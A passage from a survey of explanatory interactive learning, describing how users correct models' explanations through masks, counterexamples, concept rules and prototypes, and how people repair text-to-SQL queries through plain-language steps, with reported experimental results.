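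Suppose people rank the bananas above the stand they lie on, but the model gives the bananas an α of 1 and the stand an α of 3. The pair then adds 2 to the loss. If training raises the bananas' α to 3.1 and leaves the stand's at 3, the order is correct and the pair adds nothing to the loss. The reward has made the model use the bananas more without reducing its use of the stand.

Rewarding a model for using one region does not stop it from using another. Friedrich and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts in general, and in their tests HINT did not improve accuracy on clothing images with misleading patches. Their version replaced HINT's ranking with the squared difference between a heatmap and a mask of the relevant pixels. In principle, this also penalises highlights outside the mask, so the ranking alone can't explain the failure. Penalties have the opposite weakness, since a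 model penalised for using one irrelevant feature can switch to another.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which was to train the models' attention weights to match the human maps. Many of these models have such weights built in, and they determine how much each region contributes to the later layers. This training did not reduce the models' reliance on the question. The later layers received information about the right region, but their output did not have to depend on it, and correcting an explanation is of little use if the output does not depend on what the explanation shows. HINT's gradients run from the answer back to the region, so they take the later layers into account.

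The evaluation of HINT used a dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and testing. The most frequent answer to "What sport…" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. HINT was 46.7% accurate, about 7 percentage points more than the same network without it. An earlier method for reducing language bias in that network had reached 41.2%. The people who produced the maps never saw the model's explanations, so the experiment tested training on human reasons, not a full loop of explanation and correction.

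### Changing the data

Penalties and rewards require access to the model's gradients or internal layers. Teso and Kersting designed a method that needs neither, which they named CAIPI after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. Like active learning, it works with a labelled set and an unlabelled pool. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a model to the labelled set.
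2. Select an example from the pool, show the user the prediction and its explanation, and collect the corrections.
3. For each component the user lists as irrelevant, make c copies of the example in which that component is different and the label is the same.
4. Move the example from the pool to the labelled set and add the copies.

If the user lists three words and c, the number of copies per word, is 5, the program adds fifteen copies as counterexamples. To make each one, it can give the component a random value, a specific alternative, or the value from another example of the same class. The last option could fail for the grey patches, because another 7 with a patch in the same corner has the same shade.

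Teso and Kersting explain why this works for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps the widest possible margin between two classes. With the two features from before, the score of an image is v·s + w·x. The classifier uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares for which every training example scores at least 1 if it is in one class and at most −1 if it is in the other. For an image in the first class with s = x = 1, this means v + w ≥ 1. An image in the second class with s = x = −1 gives the same condition. The smallest weights that meet it are v = w = 0.5, so the classifier relies equally on the strokes and the patch.

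Now the user marks the patch as irrelevant, and the program adds a copy of the first image with x = −1. The copy requires v − w ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives v ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are v = 1 and w = 0, so the patch no longer has any effect.

The general argument has the same form. Counterexamples that lie exactly on the margin all have the same score. If two of them come from the same image and differ only in the patch, then w multiplied by that difference must be zero, so the weight w on the patch must be zero. Counterexamples beyond the margin don't force the weight to zero, so the method only approximately prevents the model from using the irrelevant feature. The argument does not extend to neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

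Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes, after adding the same kind of patches as in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, their network's test accuracy was 48%. It rose to 82% with one counterexample per training image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. A penalty on input gradients gave 85.3%. Accuracy on the training images fell from 98% to between 92% and 94%, as expected if the network had stopped using patches that revealed the labels.

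The original images stay in the training data, which may explain why additional copies helped. If the program draws the random shades evenly from the ten used in training, then with one copy per image the patch still matches the class in 55% of the training images, and with five copies in 25%, so the shortcut becomes less reliable but does not disappear. One counterexample per image doubles the data, and Friedrich and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the training time. The fastest penalty increased training time by more than twice as much.

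All these corrections came from a simulated user and were correct and complete. In the clothing experiment, Teso and Kersting applied them to the whole training set at once. They suggest giving the counterexamples less weight with real users, who will make mistakes. Their one study with people was a questionnaire about trust and collected no corrections.

A further experiment by Teso and Kersting showed that the type of model matters. They returned to the small colour images and described each one by which of its 300 pairs of pixels matched in colour. A standard support vector machine, which minimises the sum of squared weights, spread its weights over many pairs, and the counterexamples had little effect. They had a clear effect on a version that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, and so sets most of them to zero. This version tended to learn the top-row rule, but moved towards the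 corner rule when the simulated user's corrections favoured it. Counterexamples can remove the unwanted rule only if the model can learn the other one.

Another experiment used the full loop on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. A statistical procedure had selected about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user rejected any others that appeared in an explanation. With these corrections, the model's explanations matched the selected words more closely than without them, both for the posts in the loop and for new ones. This shows that the model learned to use the selected words, but they were selected by a statistical procedure rather than by someone who knew the subject.

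Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, analysed how counterexamples affect random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Counterexamples made the boundary between the classes more likely to move, but the move did not always improve the predictions. In simulations, a filter that made no counterexamples from untypical inputs could separate the helpful ones from the others. Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which there are too few corrections relative to the rest of the data to affect the model's predictions. The thesis also replaces random alterations with ones from a generative model, which makes the counterexamples more plausible and improved image classification.

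CAIPI's corrections let users remove reasons but not add them, even when they see that the model has overlooked an important word. In *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022) proposed a method for documents that also lets users add relevant content missing from the explanation. This requires more of users, who must know what a good reason would be as well as recognise a bad one.

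### When nobody knows the right reason

All these methods require someone who can say which features are relevant or irrelevant. Ross and colleagues also devised a procedure, find-another-explanation, for cases where nobody can. It produces several models that use different features, and an expert chooses among them.

The procedure trains a first network without masks and computes its input gradients for every training image. It then automatically creates a mask of the pixels whose gradient is at least a chosen fraction of the largest gradient. A fraction of 0.67 usually covers 2–5% of the pixels. The procedure trains a second network with a penalty on those pixels, which pushes the network towards other features. It then adds the second network's most important pixels to the mask and trains a third. It stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

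On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no good rule left, and its explanations were mostly noise. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached the accuracy expected without patches, although the procedure was given no information about them. Some of the last networks in the sequence used the patches again. On the newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable, so a different explanation was not reliably a better one.

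The procedure can also fail at the first step. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example in which either of two features would separate the classes. The first network tends to use both, like the support vector machine with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both gradients are then large everywhere, so the mask covers everything and the next network has no alternative to find.

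Ross avoids this by training the networks at the same time and penalising similarity between their gradients. For gradients a and b from two networks, the penalty is

(a · b)² / ((a · a)(b · b) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty is close to 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two-feature example, one network learned to use the first feature and the other the second. On the training data they are equally accurate, and only someone who knows the subject can say which to keep.

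## Can users correct concepts, rules and examples instead of pixels and words?

A mask can mark which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part, such as its colour or shape. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) shows this with ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test images. A convolutional network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a 0 for a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the 9s in training, the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the 0. A user checking that heatmap would find no wrong pixels to mark, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. A network trained with Rieger and colleagues' penalty on the scores of single pixels, which targets this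 fault, classified only 31% of the test images with inverted colours correctly.

A user here would want to tell the system to "ignore the colour", but the system can accept that correction only if its explanations have a separate entry for colour. Several methods provide such entries, which may be attributes of objects, parts of images, named clinical signs or groups of phrases.

### Rules about objects

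In Stammer and colleagues' model, one network splits the image into objects and fills in a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. A second network predicts the class from the table. The explanation scores each cell of the table by its influence on the prediction, so it can show that the model relied on a large cube being grey.

The user replies with a rule, such as "the class depends on a large cube and a large cylinder" or "never use gray". The program turns the rule into a table of zeros and ones that matches the explanation cell by cell. A rule can apply to one image, to a class or to the whole dataset. The loss then gains two terms:

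λ Σ r(A_v, E_v) + (1 − λ) Σ r(A_s, E_s)

A_v is an ordinary mask, and E_v is the attribution map it corrects. A_s is the table made from the rule, and E_s is the explanation over the object table. The function r measures how far an explanation differs from the correction, and λ balances the two kinds of feedback.

The test used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training images. Scenes in another contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in the training images. The third class has no misleading feature. In the test images, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary.

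| Model | Accuracy with the misleading features | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Same network, corrected with masks | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Object-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Same model, corrected with rules | 100% | 91.3% |

The masks marking which objects mattered moved the convolutional network's heatmaps to those objects but hardly changed its test accuracy. Masks helped more on a larger version with seven classes, raising the network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, while rules raised the object-based model's accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%. On the three-class version, the object-based model was already 11 points ahead of the convolutional network before any corrections, so more than half of its final lead came from its design.

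A simulated user supplied these rules, which were the exact definitions of the classes. A person who knew the definitions could apply them directly to the table of objects and would not need to train a classifier on it. The single rule "never use gray" is closer to what a real user might offer. It raised accuracy on the gray-cube class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, although gray plays no part in their definitions. The rule changed the model's behaviour on every image, including many that it had classified correctly.

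### Forbidding a prototype

A table of attributes works for artificial scenes, but most photographs have no such table. A part-prototype network instead learns its own concepts from the training images. For each class, it stores a few prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image, such as a bird's head. It scores a class by how closely parts of a new image resemble that class's prototypes, and it shows the matching patches as its explanation. If the network has learned a shortcut, one of the prototypes for a bird class may be a patch of sky.

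*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a correction loop for these networks. It shows the user each prototype and the training images that activate it most. The user can forbid the prototype, for one class or all classes, or mark it as worth keeping. The program then cuts out the corresponding image patch, adds it to a list of forbidden or valid patches, and fine-tunes the network.

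The update depends on how the network measures the similarity between a prototype and an image part:

log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

Here d is the distance between their internal representations and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 when d is 0 and 0.7 when d is 1. For each class, a "forgetting" term in the loss takes the highest similarity between any of the class's prototypes and any forbidden patch. Training lowers this similarity, which pushes prototypes away from what the user rejected. A "remembering" term takes the lowest similarity to the patches marked as valid, and training raises it.

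A forbidden patch applies wherever its content appears, while a mask applies only to the image it was drawn on. Bontempelli and colleagues tested this advantage by adding coloured squares at random positions to the training photographs of three of five bird species. Forbidding three patches, one for each square, raised test performance to that of a network trained without the squares. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for responding to masked pixels, did not improve with three masks and remained below that level even with a mask for every training image.

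The gain was smaller for five species with naturally misleading backgrounds, where the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. For one species, the user forbade a prototype showing tree branches, but the network replaced it with one showing a chain, which the user also had to forbid. A classifier for detecting COVID-19 in chest x-rays had relied on marks left by the imaging process. Several rounds of corrections raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other collections. The misleading marks were so common that forbidding them was not enough, and the user also had to point out patches worth learning.

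### Correcting one prediction or the model

A concept bottleneck model uses a vocabulary that people choose before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. In what they call an intervention, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change its value, and the second part of the network then recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

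An intervention corrects one prediction but skips the last step of explanatory interactive learning, updating the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake on the next patient. It can still be valuable when an expert reviews every case. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A program took the true values from radiologists' existing readings, so the experiment did not test how well a doctor would correct the model at work.

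In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) made interventions reusable by adding a memory. When a user corrects the concepts predicted for an image, the program stores the corrections with the network's internal representation of the image. If a later image's representation is within a chosen distance of the stored one, the program applies the same corrections automatically, still without changing the network's weights.

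With simulated interventions, the memory raised accuracy on altered bird photographs from 64.8% to 69.1%, while fine-tuning the network raised it to 74.7%. The memory did better than fine-tuning when one digit was almost missing from the training data (94.0% against 91.8%). On digits with misleading colours, the memory raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, but fine-tuning reached 88.1%. A memory of past mistakes seems to work best for a limited group of similar errors. Fine-tuning worked better for shortcuts, which can affect images throughout the dataset.

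Interventions also help only when the predicted concepts are wrong. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the concepts are right but the answer is wrong, either the concept list lacks something the task requires or the second part of the network relies on a misleading correlation. A rule like those in the object-based model can address the misleading correlation.

### Switching off a learned text feature

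Text classifiers also learn features that people can inspect. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, worked with convolutional networks that turn each text into 30 numbers, or features, from which a final layer computes the class. For each feature, their program displays a cloud of the training phrases that activate it most. People choose the class the cloud is relevant to, or answer that it could be either. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the feature supports, the program switches the feature off:

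p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

In this formula, f holds the features, W and b are the settings of the final layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones and multiplies W cell by cell. Switching off a feature sets its column of Q to zero. The program then retrains W and b on the original data. Unlike a penalty, the column of zeros makes it impossible for the network to use the feature.

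Ten crowd workers judged each cloud. In one test, classifiers had learned to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism partly by the writers' names. The workers' answers switched off 14 of the 30 features on average. The F1 score fell slightly on newsgroup posts, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names were useless.

Results on gender bias were mixed. For classifiers that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses, the workers' choices reduced a measure of the gap between men's and women's false-positive rates from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. For classifiers of abusive language, the same procedure made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and mention women, and the workers left these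 features on. A single annotator then switched off every feature with prominent gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced three of the four measures of bias and left the other about the same, but lowered the F1 score by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

A switch is a crude correction for a feature that combines a useful pattern with a harmful one. The work also grows with the number of features, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT, a language model widely used at the time, has 768 before its final layer.

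### When the model's concept is not the user's

A model may not use a named concept as a person would. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error, because the second part of the network had learned to work with the first part's own version of each concept. The model that did best after full correction was one whose second part had trained on true concepts from the start, but without corrections it was slightly less accurate than the others.

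One cause of such mismatches is leakage, in which a concept's value carries extra information about the answer. A number labelled "bone spur" might also encode something about joint width, and a user who overwrites the number deletes that information too. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes training penalties that limit this extra information. In simulated interventions on the resulting models, accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected concepts. Restricting concepts to yes or no also limits leakage, but models with this restriction started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected.

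Correct edits can also make correct predictions wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated edits raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%, correcting 61% of the errors but changing 10% of the predictions that had been right. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, edits raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% and changed fewer than 3% of the correct predictions. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), suppressing randomly chosen concepts as a control barely affected the model's confidence, while suppressing influential concepts that were absent from the image corrected many errors. With the concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such edits corrected 19% more of the wrong predictions than in a comparable model without one.

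Somebody must also define the concepts and label the data with them. Koh and colleagues' bird models needed labels for 112 attributes. These labels were so noisy that the researchers gave every bird of a species the value most common in that species. The bottleneck models misclassified 19.9% to 24.3% of the birds, while the standard network misclassified 17.5%. On x-rays, the bottleneck models were as accurate as the standard one, and one version matched it with only about a quarter of the data. Named concepts can also protect against shortcuts without any correction. When the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed between training and testing, the standard network's error was 63% and the bottleneck models' was 48% to 50%. Each attribute appears in several species, and so against several backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of the attribute.

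With a long list, users must also decide what to check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people attend to. Koh and colleagues checked the x-ray concepts in an order chosen on held-back data and needed only two for a large gain. They checked groups of bird attributes in random order and needed several for a large gain.

### Examples and positions instead of names

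Users can point to examples of a concept instead of naming it. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often predict that the second sentence follows whenever it reuses the words of the first. For example, a model may wrongly predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge". No single word causes this error, so highlighting words would not explain it.

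Their program uses influence functions to find the training examples that most affected a prediction. The user rates each one from 1 to 5 by whether it shares the test case's misleading pattern. The program then makes ten reworded copies of the example for each rating point and fine-tunes the model on them.

One expert rated 20 influential examples for each of five hand-picked cases. The table shows the effect on BERT's accuracy for new sentence pairs that share their words:

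| | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Copies without the expert's ratings | 99.3% | 3.8% |
| Copies according to the expert's ratings | 92.7% | 20.8% |

Without ratings, every example counted as a 5, so the expert-rated version had no more copies than the unrated one, and its advantage cannot come from extra data. Even so, guessing would have been right 50% of the time on the harder pairs. The choice of cases also mattered. With randomly chosen cases, accuracy on the harder pairs was about 2% whether or not the expert rated the examples. For another misleading pattern, hand-picking the cases raised accuracy from 5.7% to 32.3% without ratings, and adding ratings raised it to 41.6%. Much of the user's contribution there was knowing in advance what kind of mistake to look for.

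Teso and colleagues describe a related method in which the user sees the training examples that support a prediction and corrects any wrong labels. This doesn't stop the model from learning a shortcut from correctly labelled examples.

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets users edit a model's latent space, the internal representation from which it computes its answer. The tool shows this space as a two-dimensional plot with a dot for each input, and users drag dots or whole classes to new positions. The training loss then gives equal weight to the usual cross-entropy and to a term that penalises differences from the new layout in class centres, spread within classes and distances between classes.

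Fourteen participants used the tool on a set of small photographs and on data from wearable sensors. Their best runs beat ordinary training by 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points, reaching 87.3% and 75%, and even their worst runs beat it. But participants used conflicting strategies, such as moving similar classes apart or bringing them together. If conflicting edits all help, part of the benefit may come from the added loss term and not from what people know about the data. A comparison with automatic edits would help to settle this. Users also cannot give a reason for an edit by dragging a dot, such as a suspicion that the model relies on the background.

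### Asking about a missing feature

In robotics, the fault can be a feature that the model has failed to learn. Robots can learn a task from demonstrations by inferring a reward function, a formula that scores movements by features such as how upright a cup stays. If the demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy keeping the cup level. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the ambiguity by giving a movement τ a probability proportional to

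exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total for feature i over the movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the demonstrations paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ gives the same probability, and more demonstrations of the same kind provide no information about it.

Their method looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, using simulations to establish how much variation is normal. The robot then names one of these features, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it updates the reward function, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

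Twelve people tested the explanations by guiding a real robot arm by hand. Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed them its current behaviour. After watching that behaviour, people often misjudged which feature the robot had neglected.

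The improvement depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all features equal weight, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation helped mainly by giving the robot grounds to assume what people were attending to. It did not significantly reduce their workload, and five people preferred it while five preferred watching the robot's behaviour. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results do not show what happens when it asks about the wrong one. The method also requires a list of candidate features, and the robot cannot ask about a concern that is missing from the list.

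## Can people correct a semantic parser by correcting its explanation?

A semantic parser turns a question in ordinary language into a formal query, which a computer runs to get the answer. Most research on correcting these systems concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Many people know what a database contains but cannot read SQL. If the parser turns their question into the wrong query, the answer may still look reasonable, but they can check a plain-language explanation of the query. This explanation has an advantage over a heatmap or a list of words because the query it describes fully determines the answer.

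### From a wrong query to a repaired one

Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, give an example with a table of locations that has columns for names and addresses. The user asks for all locations whose names contain the word "film", and the parser produces this query:

`SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

The query finds the right locations but returns their addresses. A program can translate it, clause by clause, into steps that the user can read:

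1. Look in the table of locations.
2. Keep the records where the location name contains "film".
3. Return the address.

The third step is wrong, and the comment in the example is "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". A correction program has to work out which part of the query this refers to and change it:

`SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'`

Over 78% of the wrong queries that Elgohary and colleagues collected could be corrected with three or fewer edits.

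### Describing the mistake in free text

The example comes from SPLASH, a dataset that Elgohary and colleagues built from the mistakes of a parser called Seq2Struct. The questions came from Spider, which has 10,181 questions about 200 databases and a reference query for each question. Ten annotators, who did not need to know SQL, saw a question, a few rows of the database and the steps of the parser's query. They judged whether the steps answered the question and, if not, wrote a short comment on what to change. Other annotators then reworded the comments, which brought the total to 9,314 question-comment pairs.

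The annotators were good at reading the steps. They accepted 96.4% of the correct queries. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% described the whole repair, 13.5% described part of it and 5% only restated the question.

Programs had more trouble using the comments. The best model repaired 25.2% of the 962 test examples, which would raise the parser's accuracy on Spider's development questions from 41.3% to 53.7%, counting a query as correct if its clauses match those of the reference query in any order. When the comments were shuffled among the examples, the model repaired only 5.6%, so it was using their content.

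Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, raised the repair rate to 41.2% by training a model to predict edits instead of a whole new query. For the film question, the edits would remove "address" from the SELECT clause and add "location name". They also trained the model on 50,000 artificial examples, made by damaging correct queries in known ways and generating matching comments from templates. The model's edits left fewer errors in 72% of the test queries but more in 17%.

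A version of NL-EDIT that was not given the comments still repaired 19.8% of the queries, so the comments account for only about half of NL-EDIT's repairs. Parsers make some mistakes so regularly that a second model can learn to fix them from the question and the displayed steps alone. The steps also matter because people refer to them in their comments. Without the steps, the repair rate was 26.8%.

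Free text works worst for large mistakes. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023) reports that the comments in the SPLASH dataset are typically noisy and inaccurate when the parser has omitted or wrongly added a subquery (a query inside the main one). One such comment is just "don't repeat". The paper's experiments excluded these examples, 652 of which were in the training set.

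### Answering questions about doubtful parts

A system can instead ask about the parts of a query that are most likely to be wrong. Yao, Su and colleagues (2019) did this with MISP in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*. The parser builds a query one component at a time and gives each component a probability. If the probability falls below a threshold, MISP asks the user a yes-or-no question. For the film query, it might ask, "Does the system need to return information about address?" If the user answers no, MISP rules out that component and the parser tries its next most likely choice.

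With MISP, the user doesn't have to find or explain the parser's mistakes. But MISP generates questions only about components the parser predicts with low confidence, so it misses mistakes the parser makes with high confidence.

Yao and colleagues first tested MISP with a simulated user who answered from the reference query. On WikiSQL, a set of simpler questions about Wikipedia tables, the SQLova parser returned the right result for 85.3% of questions alone and 93.9% with the simulated user's answers. MISP asked this user fewer than one question per query on average. Three graduate students with little knowledge of SQL then worked through 100 of the WikiSQL questions. SQLova got 89% of these right alone and 88% with the students' answers. A weaker parser, SQLNet, improved from 66% to 71.7% with the students' answers, a gain about a third as large as with the simulated user.

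Part of the problem was that the students hadn't written the questions. Few people could tell what "name the city for kanjiža" means without looking at the table. When the students saw the table and the reference query beforehand, SQLova's accuracy rose to 93.7%. People asking their own questions know what they mean but don't see the correct query, so accuracy for them is probably between 88% and 93.7%.

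Newer systems choose their questions more carefully. The system in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) keeps a list of possible queries with a probability for each and asks the question whose answer should narrow the list most.

### Correcting one step at a time

When users correct individual steps instead of commenting on a whole query, they show the program where the mistake is, so it doesn't have to work that out.

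In *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction*, Mo, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tried this on questions about Freebase, a large store of facts about people, places and things. Their system breaks a query into simpler questions. Someone who asks for the official language of the country that contains the Al Sharqia Governorate might see two steps, the first to find the country and the second to find its capital. The user replaces the second step with a question about the official language, and a model turns the new step into part of the query.

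Mo and colleagues collected 10,374 dialogues of this kind in a dataset called INSPIRED. With the corrections, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 52.3% to 73.5%. Taking the parser's second guess whenever the first was wrong would have raised it to 55.8%. However, a program had already compared each query with the correct one and decided which steps to change. The 14 crowd workers only put the steps and corrections into natural English, so the experiment does not show whether users would find the mistakes.

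STEPS, the system in Tian, Zhang and colleagues' *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), lets users rewrite the steps directly. In the film query, a user changes "address" to "location name" in the third step. The program compares the old and new wording to find the mistake and what should replace it. If the user has only swapped a column, table or value, or added or removed a column to return, fixed rules make the same change in the SQL. For anything else, a model trained on 83,000 examples writes a new clause from the edited step. The rest of the query changes only as needed to make the clauses fit together.

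STEPS raised accuracy on Spider from 57.6% to 97.9% with a simulated user. This user had the reference query and replaced each wrong step with a reworded description of the correct clause. The result shows that STEPS can turn accurate descriptions into SQL.

Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with 24 people, 20 of whom knew no SQL or only the basics. Each person used STEPS and two other tools, MISP and DIY, with ten minutes per tool for eight tasks. DIY lets users replace parts of a query from drop-down menus.

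| Averages per person | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two aids to the editable steps. Pointing at a table or column name in a step highlights it in the database, and clicking a step shows the result up to that point. In an invented example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022 and sees a step that keeps only flights in January. The user changes this to "between January and March" and adds a missing step for the year.

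Thirty people tried SQLucid on eight tasks each. The first query was right in 48% of the tasks, and 85% of the tasks people completed ended with a correct query. The second figure leaves out skipped and unfinished tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. On average, participants solved about 5.6 of the eight tasks, or 70%, in the ten minutes. In a smaller study with eight people, the two aids mainly saved time. Participants completed an average of 6.4 tasks with them and 4.9 with the text alone, but accuracy on completed tasks was similar (84.3% and 81.6%).

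The designers of STEPS and SQLucid ran these studies, and participants could not edit the SQL by hand. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes a test of older tools in which participants could do so. Its 26 participants, 17 of whom knew at least some SQL, tried to repair incorrect queries. They succeeded in 55% of cases by editing the SQL, 56% with DIY, 53% with MISP and 60% with a tool that draws the query as a graph, but the differences were not statistically significant. An explanation therefore did not guarantee better repairs, at least for people who could often work on the query directly. The much better results with STEPS and SQLucid suggest that how people can respond to the explanation matters a great deal.

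### A faithful account of the query

A faithful explanation describes what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is hard to establish for an attribution map, which only summarises the effect of many weights, but a translated query avoids this problem because its steps are what the database does to get the answer. STEPS splits the SQL into clauses according to its grammar and translates each one by fixed rules, so the same query always produces the same steps. For example, SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". STEPS lists the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out.

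Translation rules guarantee an accurate explanation only for the queries they cover. SPLASH used 57 templates, which covered 85% of the queries in Spider. Of the 607 development questions that Seq2Struct got wrong, 96 had no explanation for a user to correct. Mo and colleagues trained a model to reword their stiff template questions, which makes the steps easier to read, but the rules no longer guarantee their accuracy. The same applies when a language model writes the steps. *SQLucid* warns that such a model may produce a plan with nonsensical steps.

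Even a perfect translation of a query doesn't explain the parser's choices. The steps for the film question show that the parser chose the address column, but not why. A parser can also produce a correct query for the wrong reasons, and then the user has no wrong step to mark and can't detect the problem from the steps. One likely shortcut is matching words in the question to the names of tables and columns. The STEPS experiments included Spider-Syn, a version of Spider that replaces such words with synonyms. SmBoP, a parser trained on the original questions, was 74.5% accurate on Spider and 57.2% on Spider-Syn.

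*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* examines the parser's reasons more directly. Two annotators marked the important words in 200 Spider questions, and a program estimated which words the parser, SmBoP, relied on by replacing words and observing the effect. The two sets of words overlapped significantly more when SmBoP's query was correct. The overlap was about the same for all types of error, though, so low overlap may indicate an error but does not show which clause to fix.

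Users can also misjudge an accurate explanation. About one in seven queries that people completed with SQLucid was still wrong. The paper's first author, who knew the tool well, completed 100 tasks with 89% accuracy, and five of the failures were misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". The explanation step described the query correctly, but spotting the mistake required knowing how the data were stored.

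### Repairing a query or improving the parser

None of the systems described so far learns from its users' corrections. Elgohary and colleagues say they aim to fix the current query, and they do not retrain the parser. MISP, STEPS and SQLucid likewise leave their parsers unchanged, so a parser can make the same mistake on the next question. These systems complete the first three steps of explanatory interactive learning but apply the fourth only to the current answer, just as a doctor's correction to a concept bottleneck model changes only the current prediction.

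Elgohary and colleagues mention an earlier system by Iyer and colleagues (2017) that did retrain its parser. Its users judged whether answers were right rather than giving feedback on an explanation. Queries whose answers they judged right went into the training data, and crowd workers wrote correct queries to replace the others.

When the parser is a language model, a system can store corrections and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on BIRD, a set of questions about realistic databases. Many of these questions depend on facts that the model cannot guess, such as which of several tables holds the figures on free school meals. Each question comes with expert notes on such facts. Cook and colleagues hid the notes from the parser and gave them, together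 with the correct query, to a second copy of GPT-4o that played the expert. This simulated expert described what was wrong with each attempt until the query was correct or the exchange became too long.

With this feedback, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 33% to 91%. The gain was much smaller for new questions about the same databases, where stored experience from earlier feedback raised accuracy from 32.4% to 51.3% without further help.

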